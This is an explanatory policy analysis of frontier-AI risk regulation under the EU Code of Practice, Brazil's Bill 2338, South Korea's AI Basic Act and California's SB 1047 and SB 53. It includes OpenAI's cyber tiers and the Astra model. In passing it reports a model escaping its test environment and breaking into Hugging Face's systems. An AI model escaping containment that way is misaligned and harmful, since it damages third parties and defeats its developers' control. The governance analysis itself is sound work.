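A signatory first writes a safety framework, a general policy that it applies to each model. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model under Article 52, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. During development, it runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a set amount. Before release, it does a full assessment.

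After identifying the risks, the signatory analyses each one. It writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers outside information such as incident records and forecasts, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate".

The Code sets detailed rules for testing because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out an ability as the attackers in the scenario would, for example by giving the model tools or training it further. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.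 In the second case, the signatory must allow for the added uncertainty.

The signatory then compares the results with its risk tiers, levels of risk defined by what a model can do. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks above. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory writes the tiers itself and describes in its framework which safeguards each would require. It also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The signatory sends the complete framework to the AI Office but does not need the office's approval.

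When a model reaches a tier, the signatory must still decide whether the risk is acceptable given the safeguards, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or attackers get around the safeguards. The tiers therefore mainly trigger duties, since a more capable model needs better protection. They limit capability when no available safeguard is good enough, because a signatory may continue to develop, market or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

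If a signatory can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before going any further.

Safeguards against misuse include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users. Signatories must also protect the model against theft by at least insiders and a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. This requirement doesn't apply if anyone can already download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would gain little.

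Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. In it, the signatory must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. The report also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the office can judge the results for itself. For its most capable models, a signatory generally has to update the report every six months. Reports of serious incidents have shorter deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

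Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Under the Code's recommended arrangement, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks and may not also run research or products. Internal auditors or a similar body check on the board's behalf that risk management works. Signatories must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can raise concerns. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for dividing up the roles, which it identifies as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

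### A worked example: OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework that the company maintains under the Code, and it doubles as OpenAI's framework under California law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May. It has three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Help about as much as public sources do, or give material technical help with known methods of attack |
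| 2 | Remove bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | With tools but without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal |

OpenAI cannot test Tier 3 directly, because that would mean letting a model attack real critical systems. It instead uses substitute tasks and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached the tier. A high score does not prove that the model has reached it, though a low score can help rule this out. OpenAI therefore adds evidence from human experts who attack systems with the model's help, and from outside evaluators, before making an overall judgement. It treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on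 a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to bring them out. In some past cases, OpenAI treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

OpenAI applied this approach to Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026. In early August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused some work and slowed the model down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September after further tests, concluded that the model had reached the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps.

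OpenAI was applying the "Critical" threshold from its older Preparedness Framework, which it maintains alongside the one for the Code. But its description of Astra's abilities is so close to the first half of Tier 3 that the model almost certainly reaches that tier as well.

In the public summary, OpenAI commits only to holding back a model until the remaining risk is acceptable, without assigning particular safeguards to each tier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific about timing. The company must sufficiently reduce the risk from a "High" model before deployment, and from a "Critical" model during development, even if it has no plans to deploy it. Requiring this during development is sensible for hacking ability, because a model can break into other companies' systems from a test environment, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent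 compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tier 3 is OpenAI's highest, so if Astra is at Tier 3, OpenAI would need to define a fourth.

### Should companies write their own thresholds?

Under the Code, the company that wants to release a model also decides which abilities would make it too dangerous to release. Critics of this arrangement can find support in the companies' own frameworks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Two experts could see the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed this threshold, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.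 The threshold is also hard to match with any of OpenAI's three tiers.

OpenAI's public summary contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Unless its full framework includes such tiers, OpenAI is not following the Code on this point.

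Competition may also weaken the thresholds. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers which models are already available. If similar models have few safeguards, it judges that its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI may likewise adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to check first that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Each company's reasoning makes sense on its own, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

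A company can also change a threshold as its model approaches it. Constantin reports that OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to "Critical". OpenAI also added monitoring, which suggests that it was not simply loosening its rules. Still, the Code lets a signatory change its tiers without the AI Office's consent if it explains the change and the framework remains state of the art.

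Defenders of the Code reply that regulators cannot yet write better thresholds. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the experts who led the drafting say AI Office staff are so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody is assigned to follow frontier research. They wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit, more than twice as many as it has. Official thresholds could also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's highest cyber tier was barely three months old when the company announced that Astra had abilities matching it, and a legislature would have needed longer than that to amend a law.

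This reply is convincing for describing dangerous abilities and designing tests for them, since the companies know their models best. It is less convincing for deciding how much risk the public should accept, which requires no inside knowledge of a model. A regulator could set that level and leave companies to prove that they meet it. This would be hard to enforce now, because risk estimates are so rough that under the Code an estimate can be a single word. But the AI Office already holds the signatories' full frameworks. It could compare them, publish a minimum set of tiers based on the best, and ask for advance notice whenever a company wants to loosen its own tiers.

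## Brazil's Bill 2338

Bill 2338 of 2023, Brazil's main proposal for an AI law, uses the EU's term "systemic risk" differently, to mean serious effects on people's fundamental rights, regardless of how capable the system causing them is. The bill sets no compute or capability threshold, so a regulator or the courts would have to decide which systems present such a risk.

### Status in December 2026

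The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments and an agreement between the party groups (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, is now examining it. Luísa Canziani chairs the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur, drafts its version of the bill. The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), scheduled hearings from June to September 2025, followed by Ribeiro's report and a vote.

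Ribeiro's report is late. In March 2026, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) was still waiting for it and asked the Chamber to leave people enough time to study it between its publication and the final vote. In June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate has to consider any changes the Chamber makes, so a prior agreement could save time.

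In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). By early December, the press had reported no text from Ribeiro and no vote. This section therefore uses the Senate's version, though the Chamber may change any part of it.

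### Systemic risk as an effect on rights

In the text before the National Congress, Article 4 defines systemic risk as "potential negative adverse effects" that come from a general-purpose and generative AI system and have a significant impact on "individual and social fundamental rights". In Brazil's constitution, individual rights include life, liberty and equality, while social rights include health, education and work. The definition resembles the one in the EU's AI Act but omits several of its conditions:

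| Element | EU AI Act | Bill 2338 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | General-purpose models | A "general-purpose and generative" system |
| Link to capability | The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities | None |
| Size | Significant impact | Significant impact |
| What the risk affects | The EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole | Individual and social fundamental rights |
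| Spread | The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain | No such condition |

The most consequential difference is that the Brazilian definition does not tie systemic risk to a model's capability. The EU definition excludes harms that much weaker models could also cause, while the Brazilian one includes them if they are serious enough. It therefore covers mediocre but widely used models, which Hacker and colleagues find the AI Act leaves out.

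CGI.br describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated abusive images of people without their consent on a large scale. The committee raises the case to criticize a different part of the bill, Article 13, which bans certain systems according to their purpose. Nobody designed Grok to produce such images, so the ban might not apply. The bill's definition of systemic risk does not depend on a system's purpose, and the images would probably meet it. It is doubtful that they would meet the EU definition, because far less capable image generators can produce similar images. Grok's underlying model could still count as a model with systemic risk in the EU because of its training compute, but these images might not be among the systemic risks its provider has to manage.

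A definition based on rights can also cover catastrophes, since an attack with a biological weapon violates the right to life. It fits damage to institutions less well, such as a loss of confidence in the banking system, because a regulator would first have to explain whose rights are at stake. The EU definition, by contrast, mentions society as a whole.

Because the definition has no technical threshold, its scope depends almost entirely on the word "significant". If a tutoring app built on a small general-purpose model gives 5,000 pupils bad advice about university admission, this affects their right to education, but the definition does not specify how many people must suffer or how badly. The Portuguese text, reproduced in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), is also ambiguous about whether the effects or the system must have a significant impact. If the system must, any adverse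 effect of a very popular chatbot might meet the definition.

The phrase "general-purpose and generative" is also ambiguous, because it could mean systems that are both or systems that are either. The bill defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and generative AI as a model designed to produce or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code. A tool that only clones voices is covered by the rules on systemic risk if either is enough, but exempt if a system must be both, even if criminals use the tool to defraud thousands of people. The singular "system" favours requiring both, but CGI.br refers to "generative or general-purpose" AI when it summarizes the bill's duties.

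Batista, who teaches at the business school Insper, would define "adverse effect" as an undesired, unintentional or unexpected consequence that can harm rights or legitimate interests, even when people use the system as instructed. He would define "adverse event" as a failure or unexpected behaviour that reveals a risk, whether or not it has caused damage. These definitions would make clear that the law covers near misses, but would not specify how large an effect must be.

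### The duties and who has them

Under Article 4, a developer is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or use it in a service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A company that distributes or uses someone else's system becomes a developer if it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose.

Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the bill sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, so even a company that removed a model's safeguards using little compute could count as a developer in Brazil. An ordinary company that adapts a model for customer service would also find it harder to be sure that it doesn't count as one.

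For most AI systems, the first step is a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment of the system's risk. Article 12 makes this optional and rewards companies that do it, for example with priority when an authority checks their systems for compliance. CGI.br calls this contradictory, because a company cannot know its duties until it has assessed the risk. CGI.br would make the assessment compulsory for everyone, with a simpler version for small companies and low-impact systems.

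Article 29 requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to document how they developed the system and assess its expected level of risk, including potential systemic risk. They must consider reasonably expected uses and the bill's criteria for prohibited and high-risk systems.

If the system presents systemic risk, Article 30 adds duties the developer must fulfil before commercial release. These include documenting its tests and the risks it could not remove, using only lawfully collected data, and publishing a summary of the training data. The developer must also write technical documentation and instructions that others in the supply chain can understand.

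Under the bill, a developer has to decide before release whether its system will have significant effects on rights, but those effects depend on how many people will use it and for what. The developer would have to forecast these effects, and an optimistic forecast would spare it the additional duties.

Under Article 12, the competent authority can change a developer's classification of its system, in collaboration with sector regulators, and can order a full assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. It must first notify the developer and give it a chance to defend itself. The article refers to a system's degree of risk in general, but Article 29 uses the same kind of assessment to look for systemic risk, so the authority could probably use this power to overrule a developer that found none. This would resemble designation in the EU, though without a list of criteria comparable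 to Annex XIII.

After release, companies that learn of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights must report it immediately to the sectoral authority. They must also tell the other companies in the chain.

The bill is weak on incidents during development, as is EU law. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests under real conditions. If a model escaped from a developer's test environment and hacked into another company, as happened to Hugging Face, the developer could argue that the law did not apply. Article 30 gives some support to the opposite view, because a duty to document tests before release makes little sense if the law does not cover anything before release. But a duty to document tests does not require developers to carry them out safely.

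### Who could set a threshold

The Senate's text does not expressly give anyone the task of setting a threshold for systemic risk. For high-risk uses, such as recruitment software and some medical systems, it has a detailed procedure. Article 15 lets regulators add new uses to the list according to the probability and severity of the harm and at least one of ten criteria. The criteria include:

- whether the harm is reversible
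- whether the system significantly affects vulnerable groups
- how far a lack of transparency hinders supervision
- a high potential for "systemic damage, such as to cybersecurity"
- the extent and probability of the risks, taking into account the developer's safeguards and the expected benefits

None of the ten criteria concerns training compute, benchmark scores or the number of users. A regulator could still use such figures as evidence, for example to argue that harm from a system with 50 million users is harder to reverse. The last criterion listed above differs from the EU's approach to systemic risk, under which a provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards.

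Under Article 16, regulators must allow public participation, analyze the regulation's impact and let the affected industries comment before adding a use to the high-risk list. They must also provide for a transition period. A company that thinks its system is not high-risk can submit a reasoned petition with its preliminary assessment. These provisions apply only to the high-risk list, but they would be a reasonable model for a threshold on systemic risk.

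The ANPD, the national data protection agency, is the body most likely to set a threshold. The bill makes it the coordinator of a new national system of AI regulators, in which sectoral authorities keep responsibility for their own fields and are not subordinate to it. As coordinator, the ANPD would issue general guidance on how AI affects fundamental rights. It could use this guidance to explain when an effect is significant and include a compute figure as an indication of significance.

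Article 32 also lets the competent authority, together with the other regulators, simplify or waive the duties for general-purpose and generative systems, depending on the risk and the state of the technology. The ANPD could, for example, waive the duties in Article 30 for systems trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. This would create a threshold in practice without changing the definition of systemic risk. The ANPD would have to justify the waiver by showing that the exempted systems are low-risk, which would be difficult for a small model with millions of users.

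### The companion bill

The federal government's Bill 6237/2025 would give the ANPD's powers a more secure legal basis. In Brazil, only the president can propose laws that give new duties to executive agencies. Bill 2338 began in the Senate, so a court might strike down the parts that empower the ANPD, and any threshold the agency had set could become invalid too. CGI.br explains that the government's bill is meant to fix this possible defect.

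The companion bill also makes the ANPD the residual regulator, responsible for economic and social activities that have no regulator of their own. There it would have full powers to make rules, supervise companies and punish violations, covering the development and distribution of AI models as well as their use. This matters for general-purpose systems because they do not belong to any one sector. If a chatbot answers questions about both medicines and loans, then under Bill 2338 alone its developer might not know which sectoral authority to notify of a newly discovered risk, and the health and banking regulators might each expect the other to act.

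Even the companion bill leaves some doubt about the scope of the ANPD's residual powers. They might not cover a bank's chatbot, which already has a regulator, although they would normally cover the model it runs on. The two bills would need to divide this responsibility clearly for the ANPD to set one threshold for all models.

### Flexibility against legal certainty

The IAB, an institute of Brazilian lawyers, made the broadest argument against technical thresholds in its opinion on the Senate's July 2024 draft. It argued that rules based on technological standards quickly become obsolete, and that the law should instead apply general principles to how people use AI. This is a good reason to keep a number such as 10^25 out of a statute. But the argument also counts against special duties for general-purpose models, because those duties apply before anyone has chosen a use.

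CGI.br makes a more limited case for letting regulators extend the high-risk list, so that the law can cover systems Congress did not foresee. It wants the law to set objective criteria in advance, and it would require regulators to give technical reasons for each extension and allow companies reasonable time to adapt. Ribeiro may hold a similar view. At a forum in Lisbon in June 2026, he defended a "living law" for AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). The phrase suggests rules that regulators can update, but it is unclear how much he would leave to them.

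Batista, however, warns that if the law doesn't address an issue, each authority can make different demands, which would hold back the market. He was arguing for clearer definitions and better information for users, but the same concern applies to an undefined threshold. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, blames legal uncertainty on the lack of a specific AI law and asks for clear rules that promote innovation. Its complaint gives Congress a reason to pass a law soon, even one that leaves details to regulators. Startupi points out that companies meanwhile already have to follow the electoral court's rules on AI.

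A statute could meet most of CGI.br's conditions and address much of Batista's concern by stating the criteria and letting a regulator choose the figure. The Senate's text does this for high-risk uses, but for systemic risk it provides only a definition, so companies have little certainty and the ANPD has little guidance.

The ANPD would also need people who can test models. A capability threshold would require it to measure dangerous abilities, which is difficult even for the EU's AI Office. A threshold based on effects would require different evidence, such as user numbers, complaints and studies of how a system treats different groups. Gathering this evidence is closer to a data protection agency's usual work, but most of it becomes available only after release. The ANPD could avoid much of this work by adopting the EU's compute threshold, but it would then exclude many of the less capable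 but widely used systems that the Brazilian definition covers and the European one does not.

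## South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike Brazil's bill, South Korea's AI Basic Act is in force and sets a compute threshold. It took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a government decree that fills in the details, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting start-ups and data centres.

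Articles 31 to 36 contain the main duties for companies. Their official English headings appear in a translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026). Article 31 covers transparency, such as labelling AI-generated images. Article 32 sets safety duties for systems trained with a very large amount of compute, often called "high-performance AI". Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact AI", a category based on how a system is used.

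### Two meanings of "high-impact"

Article 2 defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed field. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by Georgetown University's CSET, lists fields including energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, school assessment, and decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending. The government can add others by decree.

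The EU's "high-impact capabilities", by contrast, depend on how powerful a model is, regardless of its use. Two hypothetical systems show the difference. A bank trains a small program on its old loan records to score applicants, using 10^15 FLOP, which takes an A100 chip about three seconds at full speed. Another company trains a leading chatbot with 3 x 10^26 FLOP, and people use it to write and to program.

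| | Loan program | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact AI (South Korea) | Yes, if it largely determines who gets a loan | No, unless someone uses it in a listed field |
| Safety duties for very large systems (South Korea) | No | Yes, if it also meets two conditions besides compute |
| High-impact capabilities (EU) | No | Presumed |
| High-risk AI (EU) | Yes | Depends on the use |

The closest EU equivalent of South Korea's "high-impact" is therefore "high-risk". The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can also fall under both Korean tracks. If the bank used the chatbot to decide on loans, both sets of duties could apply.

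### What counts as high-impact AI

Under guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, AI used in a listed field counts as high-impact only if the risk is also serious. This depends on how many people the risk could affect, how badly and how often, and how much control people really have over the outcome. In a column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo gives an example from hiring. A program that corrects typing errors in CVs only helps the staff, while one that ranks applicants in effect decides whom the company rejects. Lee doubts that a manager's signature changes this if the manager simply adopts the ranking.

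A company must review whether its system is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm the result. If it is, the company must manage its risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the company must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

When the Act took effect, the government interpreted the definition of high-impact AI more narrowly than Lee. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government considered no domestic service high-impact yet, although self-driving cars at Level 4 or above might qualify in future. Jie described the category as fully automated systems in critical sectors. This reading is surprisingly narrow because the Act names hiring and lending, where software often produces a score and an employee makes the final decision.

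The bank in the example might even fall outside the Act. Kang Ji-won, another lawyer, explained why at a seminar covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). The Act applies to businesses that provide AI, but a bank that builds its own scoring program provides loans and uses the AI only internally. The bank could argue that it need not tell applicants about the program, which would make it harder for them to challenge a refusal. Kang does not claim that this argument would succeed, but wants the Act to rule it out.

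### The test for very large systems

The safety duties in Article 32 apply only if a system meets all three conditions in the decree, as set out in a November article from ZDNet Korea, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026):

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

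Article 32 refers only to compute and leaves the threshold to the decree, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The other conditions come from the decree, so the government could tighten or drop them without a National Assembly vote. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the September 2025 draft already combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with criteria on technology and risk that the minister would set by notice. Some summaries, including Cooley's, give only the compute figure, which makes the test look broader than it is.

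The threshold is ten times the EU's, and the other conditions can exempt even a system above it. If a company used 2 x 10^26 FLOP to train a system that only restores old films, the system would meet the compute condition and probably the technology condition, but it would be unlikely to seriously affect anyone's safety.

In the EU, such a company would have to notify the Commission and try to rebut the presumption. It would not have to do this under the Korean test, since compute alone creates no safety duties. But "state-of-the-art" and "broad and serious" are much harder to apply than a compute figure. A developer seeking to avoid the duties could admit that its system meets the compute threshold but dispute the other conditions, and the ministry would probably have to show that the system met every condition before ordering the developer to comply.

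Because a system must meet all three conditions, South Korea's test also excludes every system under 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous. This includes a small model that has acquired a larger one's abilities through distillation. The EU, by contrast, can designate a model below its compute threshold.

### Safety duties and foreign companies

A company whose system meets the test must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, including during development. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. These duties resemble the core of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but they do not expressly include adversarial testing or protecting the model against theft, though a serious risk assessment would have to consider theft.

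The Act is less clear about which company has these duties. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it covers both developers, who build and provide AI, and deployers, who offer products or services based on a developer's AI. Chambers describes Article 32 as applying to operators "using" systems above the threshold. Read literally, that wording would include a Korean start-up that runs a tutoring service on an American company's model, although the start-up could not reduce risks during training and might not know how much compute the developer used. *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로* (박, 2026) reports that a study group advising the ministry wants to clean up the Act's overlapping terms for developers, deployers and users.

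The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer AI in South Korea. Under Article 36, those above certain thresholds must appoint a local representative to deal with the government. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, gives the thresholds as 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in annual revenue, 10 billion won (about $7 million) from AI services, or a million daily users in South Korea. These measure the size of a business rather than the power of its models. A foreign laboratory with an extremely capable model but little revenue and few Korean users could therefore have safety duties without having to appoint a local representative for the ministry to contact.

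### Penalties and the grace period

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate a company and order it to suspend or correct what it is doing. According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, a company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to 30 million won under Article 43, which Jie puts at about $20,300. In the EU, even a company with a small turnover can be fined up to €15 million, several hundred times as much. No company that can afford 10^26 FLOP of training would change its plans over the Korean fine. An order to suspend a service would hurt it far more, at least if it has many Korean customers.

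The government announced a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which it would advise companies instead of fining them. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that the government would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. Lee's column stresses that the duties already apply and that the grace period postpones only the sanctions.

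The grace period will end in January 2027 unless the government extends it. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension on 8 December. The federation argued that companies should not face fines while the transparency standards are unclear and the detailed rules for high-impact AI are unfinished. It quoted a developer who feared having to rebuild systems once the rules changed. In a survey published in January, only 2 percent of 101 start-ups had a plan and were preparing to comply.

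These complaints have little to do with Article 32, and neither do many of the questions that companies send to the ministry's support desk. Of 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 were about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The ministry could give small companies more time to label images and still let the grace period end for the developers of the largest systems, who are unlikely to lack lawyers.

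### A test that no model met

Officials presented the safety duties as a world first, although the EU's comparable duties already applied. South Korea's duties covered no one when they took effect. Jie reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the test.

Compute alone does not explain this, because Grok 3 had crossed 10^26 FLOP almost a year earlier, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The government must either have doubted that figure or thought that Grok 3 did not meet another condition, perhaps because newer models had overtaken it.

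By early December 2026, the government had not publicly named any model that met the test. But its assessment from January is now hard to defend. In July, President Lee Jae-myung told ministries to prepare for losing access to Anthropic's model Mythos, whose export the US government had restricted. Mythos can find software flaws at an expert level and plan ways to break into systems, according to *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026). A model with these abilities is surely state-of-the-art and could seriously affect public safety. It should therefore meet the test if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic offers it in South Korea.

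Korean models will probably take longer to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July that the government was giving each company in its national model programme 753 Nvidia B200 chips, and that matching Mythos would take about 10,000. A B200 has a peak speed of roughly 2.25 x 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 percent of peak, 753 of them would need almost five years to perform 10^26 FLOP, while 10,000 would need about four months. The national programme therefore falls below the threshold for now, but the government's plans could bring a Korean model above it.

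Critics see the Act as weak, a charge Min made in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree. A test that nobody meets is a good example, since it produces no risk assessments and gives the ministry no practice in reading them. Kim Sung-won and other members of the National Assembly similarly argue that the Act lacks proper safety management for high-risk models. The bill they introduced on 3 August would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) lists it among nine amendment bills from the summer. Article 32 already provides some of what the sponsors want, but it is of little use to them if the government never applies it.

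In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the think tank ITIF called compute thresholds blunt and objected to the burden of reporting on processes rather than results. For Article 32, at least, that burden has so far been close to zero.

Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters that the legislation "didn't pass because it's perfect," but because the country needed a foundation for further discussion. Bae argued in September that a country trying to catch up should not slow down as a leading one might, though he also wanted "brakes" that work, according to *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026). The ministry's study group likewise favours minimal regulation, because it sees no particular problems so far and competition is fierce.

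Kim has a point that a rule that covers nobody when it takes effect can still be useful, because the duties are already in place when a model qualifies and the legislature does not have to act in a hurry. But this works only if someone notices that a model qualifies, and two of the three conditions have no numerical threshold to check against. The ministry could fix much of this without amending the Act by publishing its assessment of each leading model and naming the condition that any exempt model fails.

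## California's Senate Bills 1047 and 53

Senator Scott Wiener has taken two bills on frontier models through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024. He signed the second, Senate Bill 53, a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Both bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SB 1047 originally also had capability criteria, but legislators removed most of them before the final vote.

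### Capability in the first drafts of SB 1047

The 8 April 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) used capability to decide which models the bill covered, which developers had the main duties, and which models were too dangerous to train or release.

The draft covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second test allowed for progress in training methods. If a company in 2027 needed only 2 x 10^25 operations to match such a model, the bill would have covered the new model too.

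The main duties depended on whether a model might have a "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes the model committed on its own, and threats of similar severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

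Before training a model, the developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety. It could do so if the planned model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked them. A developer that certified this under penalty of perjury avoided most of the duties. Any other developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol before training started. It then had to test the finished model, and could still be exempted from the remaining duties if the results were good.

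Finally, the developer could not train or release a model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone would use its hazardous capabilities to cause one of the harms.

### Why legislators removed the tests

The California Legislature's draft of 5 June dropped the benchmark comparison. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The draft gives no reason for the change, but the comparison would have required developers to guess how a 2024 model of that size would have scored, since no model crossed 10^26 FLOP until 2025. It would also have brought in more small companies as training became cheaper, while the cost test limited the bill to well-funded companies.

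Under SB 1047's $100 million cost test, a fall in chip rental prices can exempt a model that is just as capable as one the bill covers. At 40 percent of their peak speed, H100 chips need about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the training run costs $140 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to $1.40, the same run costs about $98 million and the model is exempt.

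Amendments removed the hazardous-capability test two weeks later. *SB 1047* (2024), the accompanying analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives two reasons for abolishing the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a catch-22, in which developers had to test a model to learn whether it was exempt but could not train it until they knew. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill that treated every model above a compute threshold as inherently risky.

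The Chamber exaggerated, because a developer unsure whether its model qualified for the exemption could still train it by accepting the duties, then claim the exemption after testing. But the complaint reflects a real difficulty with using capability to trigger duties that begin before training, when nobody can measure it yet.

The committee also removed the term "hazardous capability", because the bill defined "critical harm" simply by referring to it. It objected to the condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, because the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree could argue that a person with a knife could have done the same. The new wording instead excluded harm from information that was already public. The committee called this imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

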